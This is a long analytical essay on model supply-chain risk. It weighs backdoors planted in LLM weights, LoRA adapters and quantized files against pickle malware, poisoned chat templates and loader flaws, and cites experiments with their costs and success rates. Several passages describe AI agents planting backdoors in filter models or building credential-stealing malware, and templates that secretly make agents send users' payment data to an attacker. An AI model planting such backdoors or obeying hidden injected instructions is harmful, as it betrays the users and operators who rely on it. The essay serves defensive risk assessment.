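# How serious weight-level tampering is compared with other model supply chain threats

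## What weight-level tampering is and how to measure its seriousness

A language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to its input. Many companies and research groups publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Such a model passes through file formats, websites, volunteers' conversions and several layers of ordinary software on its way to the user's computer. Security researchers call this route the model's supply chain, and an attacker can interfere at nearly every point on it.

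Weight-level tampering means changing a model's numerical weights, by editing them directly or by training the model further, so that it behaves in a way its users aren't told about. Often the hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, the trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The other supply chain threats are closer to ordinary computer crime: malicious programs packaged with the model, stolen passwords and hijacked software packages. Microsoft, which published research on a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, makes the same distinction. Tampering with a model's code is traditional malware, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoored model doesn't need to contain any malicious code, because it has learned to misbehave when the trigger appears.

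In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of weight-level tampering. They trained a classifier for US road signs that mistook about 90% of stop signs with a small yellow sticker for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell by less than one percentage point. They also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, which offered 39. Hugging Face, the largest model hub today, hosted over 1.8 million by 2025, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

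### From the publisher to the running application

Heron is a hypothetical chat model. Its maker trains it on a cluster of machines and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Anyone who controls the cluster can alter the weights at this stage, whether an employee, an intruder or the company's management.

Some model checkpoints are saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file stores a sequence of instructions that a small virtual machine carries out when somebody opens the file. Kellas and colleagues explain that these instructions can import and call almost any Python function, so an attacker can build a "model" that runs the attacker's own program as it loads. Researchers have found real examples of this code-execution attack on Hugging Face. In 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors as a safer alternative. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*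 page, a safetensors file consists of a simple header and raw numbers, with nothing to execute. But in March 2025, about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories (a repository is one model's folder on the hub) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle model. Safetensors can also store backdoored weights like any others, so it does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out.

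Heron's maker now uploads the files to the hub with a password or an access token. A thief who steals the token can replace the files under the maker's name. This is a credential attack whether the thief then posts altered weights, posts malware, or only copies private material the account can reach. Someone without the token can still publish a lookalike under almost the same name.

Many users with modest hardware run a quantized copy of a model instead of the maker's files, because full-precision weights take up a lot of memory. A quantized copy stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. These copies usually come as GGUF files, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* page describes as single files holding the weights and the information needed to run them. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face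 in April 2026, and note that model makers typically leave volunteers to produce them. So a volunteer the user doesn't know has usually rewritten nearly every weight before the user downloads the file. The volunteer has also included the chat template, a small program that runs at every exchange and turns the conversation into the text the model reads.

Users may then add an adapter, commonly a LoRA, which is a small set of extra weights that changes how the larger model behaves. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), people share adapters without institutional review, and a backdoor in one is difficult to find by inspection.

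Next, a loading program opens the file. This program depends on other people's software packages, and an attacker who takes over one of them can run code on the user's machine whichever model is in use. The last stage is the application, which may be a plain chat window or an agent, a model connected to tools so that its output can run commands, change files or send data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as a loop in which software acts on the model's output and feeds the results back as input. A hidden behaviour in the model can therefore make an agent run a bad command, rather than just show the user a bad paragraph.

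Cisco (2025) sorts supply chain threats to AI into 22 types, five of which involve manipulating the model itself. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each type.

### Which changes count

Suppose someone appends malware to Heron's file and leaves every weight unchanged. The malware makes the file dangerous but doesn't change the model, so this belongs with the code-execution attacks. One way to hide such content is to make a file that is valid in two formats at once. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found missing checks in safetensors that allowed such files, and that the developers fixed the gap. A subtler attack hides the malware in the least significant bits of the weights. This also falls outside the definition, because the changes to the weights are too small to affect how the model works,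 and another program has to extract the malware before it can do anything.

A poisoned chat template is the reverse case. Fogel and colleagues altered only the template, so that it passed hidden instructions to the model whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Average factual accuracy dropped from 90% to 15% with the trigger present, and they measured no loss without it. A user can't distinguish this from a backdoor in the weights, and it is fair to call it a backdoor, but it is not weight-level tampering. The difference matters in practice because the victim can swap in a clean template and keep the model, whereas a victim of altered weights has to find a clean copy or give the model up.

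The sensible test for tampering is to compare the weights a user receives with the model the publisher describes. A backdoor would count under this test even if Heron's own maker planted it during the original training, so that no clean version ever existed. Gu and colleagues already allowed for this case in 2017. Their attacker is the trainer, who may poison the training set, alter the training settings or even set the weights by hand. A malicious adapter, which changes behaviour while [the base weights stay put], also counts because it is itself made of weights.

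Poisoned training data is the hardest case to classify. An outsider might plant documents on websites that Heron's maker then collects in good faith, leaving the finished model with a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about. NIST separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Cisco groups the two together. NIST's distinction is more useful for comparing threats, because the outsider never handles the weights and can only hope that the documents survive filtering and have the intended effect. By that distinction, poisoned data counts as weight-level tampering only when the person running the training put it there on purpose. Experiments with poisoned data are still relevant, because a tamperer can train on the same material.

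Finally, suppose someone trains Heron to stop refusing dangerous requests and posts the result with an accurate label. People may have good reasons to object to that model, but it is not tampering, because its users know what they are getting. If a second person re-uploads the same file and labels it as the original Heron, that is tampering, even though the weights are identical to those in the first upload. A quantized copy is not tampering if its maker discloses the change, even though nearly all the weights have been changed to save memory.

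### Publisher tampering and third-party tampering

The maker's backdoor is publisher tampering. Third-party tampering is when someone else alters Heron or passes off another model as Heron. The standard integrity checks work only against third-party tampering.

Those checks rely on hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight changes the hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files came from the expected source and haven't been changed since. The check fails if a third party altered Heron after the maker signed it, but it correctly succeeds if the maker put the backdoor in before signing,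 because the files are exactly what the maker released. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page likewise warns users that signed uploads guarantee a file's origin, not its safety. Files signed with a stolen key also pass the check, and outsiders can't tell them from the publisher's own.

It also matters who signed the file. The maker signed the full-precision weights, but the user is running a volunteer's GGUF file. The volunteer can sign that file too, though a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy just as validly, as Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Repeating the conversion and comparing the results bit for bit would help. Debian's volunteers do the same kind of check on over 96% of that operating system's packages. Liu and Tsai looked for the records needed to repeat the conversion in 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, and none had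 a complete set. The main obstacle is that different compilers round arithmetic slightly differently, which changes the stored weights, and no repository fully records how its converter was built.

The files can still be checked by rebuilding them. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, and got one exact match from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, the compiler's rounding behaviour and the precision chosen for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on ordinary PC processors. Accepting near matches would be risky, because a targeted edit escaped the statistical test they tried. Even an exact match verifies only the conversion, so it would not reveal that the original weights were malicious.

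In practice, people often skip these checks. Gu and colleagues found a model in the Caffe Model Zoo whose file did not match its listed hash. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They guessed that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, but users still have to set up the checking at download themselves, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Publishers also often sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes releases where the signature covers the weights but not the templates and settings, so anyone can change those unnoticed. Third-party tampering is therefore detectable in principle, but someone who downloads a popular quantized copy is much less likely to detect it.

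### Measuring seriousness

The seriousness of weight-level tampering has several parts. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) breaks risk into triplets of what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* also splits likelihood into the chance that someone tries and the chance that the attempt does harm. This split is useful here because researchers can measure in the laboratory how well an attack works, but not how many people want to carry it out.

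For a supply chain attack the average cost over a year is

expected yearly loss = A × p × L

where A is the number of attempts a year, p is the share that succeed, and L is the average loss per success, added up over everyone the attack reaches. When damage builds up for as long as the attack runs, L breaks down further:

L = d × T + R

with d the damage per day, T the number of days before anyone notices, and R the cost of recovery. Recovery can mean anything from changing a password to replacing a model and rechecking a year of its work. For a smash-and-grab theft, where most of the damage happens in the first minutes, T matters much less.

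Here are two invented threats to the same group of companies, with made-up figures to show the arithmetic.

| | Common threat | Rare threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (A) | 200 | 0.1 (one in ten years) |
| Share that succeed (p) | 10% | 20% |
| Damage per day (d) | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Days unnoticed (T) | 5 | 350 |
| Recovery cost (R) | $30,000 | $2 million |
| Loss per success (L) | $50,000 | $30 million |
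| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $600,000 |

The common threat is worse by average loss, but the rare one is far worse in the worst case. In a bad year, with twice the usual number of successes, the common threat costs the companies $2 million. The rare one costs them nothing in about 49 years out of 50 and $30 million in the other. An insurer with many clients and large reserves might reasonably go by the average, but a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $30 million should not. This is why Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes. NIST likewise allows a risk to remain a set of separate values.

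The ranking by average is also sensitive to its assumptions. If attackers try the rare threat once in five years instead of once in ten, its expected loss doubles to $1.2 million and it moves into first place. An attempt rate that low is very hard to estimate from experience. Cutting the time to discovery from 350 days to 30 has an even larger effect in the other direction, lowering the loss per success to $4.4 million and the yearly average to $88,000.

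NIST treats the worst single outcome as an upper bound on a risk, but warns that the bound can fail when several losses occur together. This could happen with shared models, since if a thousand firms run the same altered checkpoint, one trigger could affect them all in the same week.

The longer a successful attack stays hidden, the more loss it causes and the longer it stays out of the public record. A short list of known incidents could therefore mean that an attack is rare or that its victims have not noticed it yet.

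## What edited and backdoored models have been shown to do

Researchers who study weight-level tampering change models in two ways. In direct editing, they overwrite particular weights with values calculated to produce a chosen response. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, mixed with ordinary examples, until it reproduces both. The two methods overlap because a training program can also work out which few weights to edit. For either method, the attacker needs access only to a downloaded copy of the weights.

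### Why ordinary benchmarks can miss a change

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score at the end. If it has 1,000 questions and an edit spoils the answer to one of them, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A backdoor that waits for a trigger need not move the score at all, because the trigger probably isn't among the questions. If the trigger turns up in a fraction f of inputs, the chance that a test of N randomly drawn inputs never includes it is

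(1 − f)^N

If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. Choosing the inputs more cleverly helps only if the tester can guess the trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* points out that a model can behave perfectly on every prompt a customer tries and still behave differently on one the customer never thought of.

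Backdoor training sometimes changes a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares backdoored models with a cleanly fine-tuned control. Their accuracy on three common benchmarks (Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC) mostly stayed close to the control's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the difference ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. A wide enough set of benchmarks might therefore show signs of tampering. But most people who download a model have no clean control to compare it with, and they would see a 10-point gain on TruthfulQA as an improvement.

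Microsoft cites Anthropic's finding that a range of safety training methods failed to remove existing backdoors from models. In CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), identical weights behaved differently on two kinds of hardware, so a model can pass an audit on one machine and misbehave on the machine where it is deployed.

### Demonstrations up to 2025

*BadNets*, the 2017 paper that used doctored stop signs, contained the main elements of later attacks. Its models only assigned labels from a fixed list, so the worst they could do was output the wrong label. A model that writes text or code can produce many more kinds of harmful output.

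In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited a single false fact into GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. Asked who first walked on the Moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. They used a published editing method but didn't report what the edit cost or how often it worked on differently worded questions. As evidence that the edit was hard to detect, they reported that the original and edited models differed by 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language. This is weak evidence, because such a benchmark is unlikely to test facts about the Moon. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with the h missing, and Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest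 in the result. The demonstration showed that the edit was possible and that Hugging Face accepted the upload, but not that anyone would have used the model by mistake.

BadSeek, from early 2025, was an attack more useful to an attacker. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes how it was made by retraining only the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with seven billion weights. The altered model behaved as if its operator had given it an extra, secret instruction. When it wrote a web page, it added a malicious script. In a second use, it screened email for fraud and rated any message from the author's domain as safe. The work was a weekend project that used fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one professional graphics card. The finished model has the same structure as the original and needs no extra code to run.

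The post illustrates BadSeek with examples but gives no success rate or benchmark scores. It also reports that BadSeek revealed its hidden instruction when asked to state its instructions. The author thought further training could easily fix this, but didn't demonstrate it.

### Demonstrations in 2026

By 2026 researchers were measuring these attacks more carefully, and much of the attention had moved to adapters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that make a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, flag incoming messages containing instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, and the resulting adapter classified all 60 malicious test messages as harmless when the trigger phrase came first. Without the phrase, its accuracy was 96%, the same as an adapter trained only on clean data.

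Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect, 20 gave an average success rate of 73%, and 24 gave 94%. A larger version of the model, with seven billion weights, was easier to corrupt. Five examples worked 58% of the time, and 15 were enough for near-complete success. A second trigger phrase reached only 79% with the same 25 examples. On Llama 3.2 1B, which belongs to a different model family, two of three poisoned adapters worked well and the third worked 30% of the time.

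An adapter backdoor can also work in a model connected to tools. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces a demonstration by the research group originsec on one consumer graphics card. The altered model called a tool to send confidential data to an outside address while giving the user a normal reply. The data were invented and the tool only wrote them to a local file, so the demonstration shows an attempted leak, not a theft from a working company.

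Some defences against such adapters work well in tests. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% accuracy and under 2% false alarms on 500 adapters, using simple statistics of the weights without running the model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for catching them before deployment. But detectors are hard to transfer from one model to another. Lelle's best weight statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the small Qwen model, but on the larger one it scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. False alarms are also a problem because public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters. A 2% false alarm rate on 200,000 clean adapters would flag 4,000 of them by mistake.

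The best-known cost figure comes from Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. In July 2026 she backdoored an open-weight (downloadable) model. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that this took about an hour and cost under $100. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026), a page on a news aggregator, reports that she used ten malicious training examples and that the result was remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on a victim's machine. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) instead describes the danger as vulnerabilities planted in code that AI writes. Both descriptions fit if the model writes vulnerable code and someone then runs it, in which case the attack also needs a careless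 developer. The headline of *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) adds that larger models are more dangerous. Lelle's comparison of two sizes of Qwen points the same way, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In October, Pillar Security announced a backdoor called BadEngram, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026). The article is an AI-drafted, human-edited version of the company's announcement, so it is best treated as the company's account. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

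Direct editing also became much more efficient. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed fewer than 6,000 of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights, or about 0.0002%, in 332 seconds. The edited model then produced an exact short marker word when given a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models always had the same most likely next word. The average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much predictions differ, was 0.000015, below the limit of 0.01 that Tanveer had set for the edited model to pass as unchanged.

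Eight prompts is a very small sample, and a marker word does no harm by itself. Some other edited models wrote text formatted as a tool command, but Tanveer didn't show any tool carrying one out. The Phi-2 figures alone also make this kind of editing look more reliable than it is, because results varied across the 18 models in the study, which ranged up to 31 billion weights. GPT-2, a small and old model, shifted by 0.926, far over the limit. On Qwen3-8B, the attack's recorded score was practically zero.

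### TrojanMaxxing

All of these attacks needed a person who understood training or editing. In *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues gave that work to AI agents, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The agents received the weights of five vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the other two read text from pictures of documents. The agents had to plant a backdoor without training, by studying the weights and rewriting some of them. They also had to design the trigger, a pattern invisible to people that changes each pixel by at most four brightness levels.

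The success rate here is the share of images for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present, excluding images that would have got that answer without it.

| Edited model | Task | Agent | Weights changed | Share of model | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 0.003% | $22.52 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 0.019% | $15.07 | 98% or more |
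| QwenGuard | Screening | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 0.023% | $18.95 | 98% or more |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 0.015% | $9.80 | 98% or more |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Screening | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 0.0003% | $29.12 | 98% or more |
| PaliGemma | Reading text | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 | 0.014% | $10 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | Reading text | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 | 0.003% | $21 | 78–100% |

Anthropic's safety filters stopped an eighth run, which used Mythos on LlavaGuard. The costs include only the agents' usage fees, not the computer, a research machine with an expensive graphics card. The timed runs that finished took one to two and a half hours.

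Performance on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The screening backdoors also worked at least 95% of the time under moderation rules new to the agents. The 78% figure comes from a set of scanned receipts, where the trigger often failed on tall, narrow images. When it failed, Qwen2-VL gave a garbled version of the attacker's text instead of the right answer.

Two other results are less encouraging for attackers. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized the edited models, only one kept both its backdoor and its normal performance at both levels of precision they tried. Most of the others lost the backdoor, and often much of their normal performance too. Users would probably delete a new model that produced gibberish after quantization. The team also gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights and asked whether somebody had edited them. Without a clean copy for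 comparison, the agent flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. The test covered a small set of models and one kind of edit, and the attackers had not tried to hide from such an audit. Still, easier access to expertise helps defenders as well as attackers.

Dabholkar and colleagues assume that an attacker would publish the edited model on a hub and that someone would deploy it. They didn't test either step.

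### The argument from cheapness

Many people conclude from results like these that tampered weights are a serious threat. ThreatCluster, for instance, moves quickly from the $100 price of Paxton-Fear's backdoor to a high potential for widespread exploitation. The full argument needs five premises:

1. An attacker can alter a good model cheaply.
2. The hidden behaviour appears reliably when the trigger does.
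3. The model otherwise passes for normal.
4. Somebody installs it where the behaviour can do harm.
5. The trigger then occurs.

There is very good evidence that models can be altered for tens of dollars or with minutes of computing. Several independent groups have done it with different models and methods.

These attacks work reliably in the best cases but inconsistently on other models and triggers. Published success rates of 93% to 100% come from attackers who could test their work and try again, and a real attacker could do the same before uploading a model. The failures therefore mean that an attacker must choose the target with some care, not that the attack rarely works.

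There is good evidence that tampered models can pass for normal on standard benchmarks, but less evidence that they can do so through months of daily use by people who know what the model should do. The swings on TruthfulQA and the breakage under quantization both suggest that clumsy tampering can be noticed. Experts may also find it by inspecting the weights, though few users do this.

Installation and the arrival of the trigger are another matter, because the experiments simply take them for granted. The researcher loads the altered model and supplies the trigger. In the formula for expected yearly loss, p was the share of attempts that succeed. It can be split into

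p = a × t × s

where a is the chance that someone installs the altered model where it can do harm, t is the chance that the trigger occurs before they remove it, and s is the chance that the backdoor then works. Laboratory success rates measure only s.

With invented values of 1% for a, 20% for t and 95% for s, p is 0.19%, or about one success in 530 attempts. At $30 an attempt, each success costs the attacker about $16,000. Perfecting the backdoor, so that s is 100%, only lowers that to $15,000. Making people ten times as likely to install the model lowers it to about $1,600, so a sensible attacker would spend the money on getting the model adopted.

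The calculation also gives some support to the argument that tampering is a threat because it is cheap. Even $16,000 is little compared with what a serious breach can cost the victim, and an attacker can repeat a $30 attack many times. But the $16,000 covers only the editing. A person who uploads 530 tampered models also needs accounts, plausible descriptions and some sort of reputation, and the hub could remove all the models if one is discovered.

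### Whether PoisonGPT was an attack on weights or on names

A common objection is that PoisonGPT depended as much on its false name as on its edited weights, because users had to mistake "EleuterAI" for EleutherAI before downloading it. The attacker could have given those users ordinary malware and gained control of their computers, which is worth far more than a wrong answer about the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin themselves say this kind of impersonation is easy to defend against, because it relies on a user's typing error and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name.

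This objection is largely right about PoisonGPT, but it is weaker against weight-level tampering in general. The imitated name only gets the file onto the machine, while the edit changes what the model does once it is there and leaves nothing for a malware scanner to recognise. Users already take adapters and quantized copies from strangers, so a tamperer can also publish under an honest-looking name of their own. Dabholkar and colleagues treat imitating a known name as optional, and they also consider an insider or intruder who alters a model already in use. Each of these routes still has a cost that the $30 figure doesn't include.

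### Whether anyone would deploy the altered models

The other objection is about quality, since cheap backdoors tend to appear in small models. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. Lelle's main experiments used 1.5 billion weights, and the largest model in *TrojanMaxxing* had 4.3 billion. Someone choosing a general assistant or a coding model would usually want something bigger and better known. It's fair to doubt that a weekend's fine-tuning produces a model that people would pick over the original.

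An attacker can start with a good existing model and only has to avoid spoiling it. BadSeek began as a capable coding model, and the image filters in *TrojanMaxxing* kept almost all their accuracy. Small models are also useful for some tasks. ShieldGemma and QwenGuard are published for content screening, where a company may prefer a small, fast model because it has to check every image. An attacker could also attract users to the altered version by tuning it to do better on some neglected task and advertising the score. This is even easier with adapters, since people expect them to come from strangers and to do one narrow thing well.

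So the objection is weak for filters, document readers and specialist adapters. It is stronger for large general models, because most of their users go to a few well-known publishers and would need a good reason to take an unknown copy. None of the demonstrations described here involved outsiders choosing a tampered model over untampered alternatives and then using it for real work. We would learn more from a blind trial of that kind, with consenting volunteers and a harmless backdoor, than from another drop in the price of tampering.

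### The remaining barriers

Cost stopped being a serious barrier to tampering with small and medium-sized models some time ago, and skill is becoming less of one. In 2025, making BadSeek still required devising a new way to retrain one layer, while the agents in *TrojanMaxxing* worked out their own edits and triggers from a written goal. Researchers built the testing system around those agents, and one run hit a safety filter, so tampering still takes some knowledge of models, but it no longer takes a specialist in model editing.

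Getting people to use a tampered model has not become easier in the same way. An AI agent can rewrite weights in two hours, but it can't make an unknown account as trusted as an established publisher that quickly.

A backdoor is easier to trigger when the attacker writes the model's input. If the tampered model is a filter, the attacker already sends it messages or images and can include the trigger in any of them, which is why so many of the strongest demonstrations involve filters. If the model answers an employee's private questions, the attacker has to guess what the employee will type or plant the trigger in a document the model will read. A common word would trigger the backdoor often, but testers would be likely to come across it too, whereas they are less likely to find a rare phrase, which may never come up in use.

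A backdoor's trigger can be broader than the attacker intended. Lelle's adapter learned to respond to a citation of one numbered internet standard, but it also responded 96% of the time to citations of other standards in the same series. This gives the attacker more ways to set off the backdoor, but also makes ordinary users more likely to set it off by accident and notice that the filter has stopped working.

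## Attacks through the code and settings that come with a model

An attacker who has persuaded someone to download a model can attack them without changing the weights. The download usually includes configuration files and a chat template, and sometimes Python scripts. Some of these files can give the attacker control of the computer before its owner has sent the model a prompt.

### How a download can run a program

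The oldest method uses the pickle format, since opening a pickle file is enough to run any program an attacker put in it. An attacker can do the same thing more openly with a loading script. Some models have unusual designs that standard software doesn't support, so their publishers supply Python files to load them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, is meant to run these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. A publisher can also use the model's page to ask people to run a script by hand.

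Whoever writes a model's configuration file may be able to choose what code the library runs. The file is plain text and mostly lists facts such as the number of layers in the model, but a field can also name code for the library to fetch and run.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

According to The Next Web (2026), the security companies JFrog and ReversingLabs each found malicious models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face in 2024. "Backdoor" here has its older sense of a program that lets an intruder into a computer. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two more malicious models, reported by ReversingLabs in February 2025, that opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's and carries out the commands it receives. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* adds that both were pickle-based and got past Picklescan, one of Hugging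 Face's scanners.

This kind of attack still worked a year later. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) described a repository that contained no model, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either passed it or not finished checking it.

The best-known case relied on an instruction to run a script, not on pickle. Someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added the instruction. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that on Windows the script installed an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and server keys and sends them to the attacker.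 On Mac and Linux, the script failed silently.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer didn't estimate how many people ran the script, and we can't infer it from the download count, because whoever faked the likes could have faked downloads too. The company also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script. One of the attackers' servers had supplied malware that a separate investigation linked to a fake package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The attackers may have treated Hugging Face as one more place to distribute ordinary malware.

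ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that JFrog reported in November 2026. A new account published a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an attack agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested it, but hasn't identified the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and which Hugging Face didn't flag. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

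*TrojanMaxxing* used agents to plant backdoors in weights for tens of dollars. The ARTEX campaign shows that agents can also write and publish conventional malware, so the low cost of using agents doesn't by itself give attackers a reason to prefer altering weights.

### A flaw in the loading library

In all of these cases except the pickle files, the victim had to run a script or turn on a risky setting. A flaw in Transformers briefly removed that requirement. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how one field in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code, even with trust_remote_code switched off. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that had the optional kernels package installed.

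Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto reported the flaw and 187 days after the vulnerable code first shipped. The public security notice came 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. Pluto rated the severity at 9.6 out of 10, and Hugging Face lowered this to 7.8.

Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was unpatched, but only 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. Automated systems install the same software repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of users. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how many installations were at risk.

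Pluto demonstrated the attack itself but did not report anyone else using it, so CVE-2026-4372 is evidence of a serious weakness but not of an actual attack. The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have seen no warning or unusual log entry. Pluto's argument that malicious models now reach mass distribution is weak, because it relies on privacy-filter's 244,000 downloads, a number that is probably fake.

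### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A poisoned chat template checks the latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds one, it adds the attacker's instruction at the top of the text the model reads, above any instructions from the application's operator. If the phrase is absent, the template produces the same text as a clean one. The user sees only their own message and the reply. The attack doesn't need to run any program outside the model software.

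Pillar Security described this attack in 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later measured it on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They tested clean and poisoned templates, each with and without the trigger, on 500 questions per combination. The drop in accuracy from 90% to 15% was an average, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell to 0.2%. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had wanted him to become a priest.

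Another test used the template to instruct models to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible and 81% when it was hidden in the page's code. They never did so without the trigger. Results were similar across four popular programs for running models.

The poisoned templates also worked on agents. In four trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase. In three others, it never reached the checkout page and sent nothing. Success varied more on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, where the hidden instruction worked 69% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, 61% on Mistral-8B and 19% on Qwen3-8B. When the attack failed on Qwen, it was mostly because the model focused on the user's task or ran out of room to reason, so the low score doesn't show that it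 resists the attack.

Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the poisoned files. Fogel and colleagues told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Users can easily compare the template in their file with the one the model's maker published, but a difference doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because companies often customise templates for good reasons.

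### The Malspark scan

In November 2026 a researcher found poisoned templates in real attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, carried out for the Malspark project. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. Together, the models had 2,428 downloads.

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
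|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Contents | A Windows trojan stored after the weights, and a template that makes the model print a command | A template that adds a hidden order for agents |
| What the victim had to do | Run the printed command | Ask a question containing "What is" through an agent allowed to run commands |

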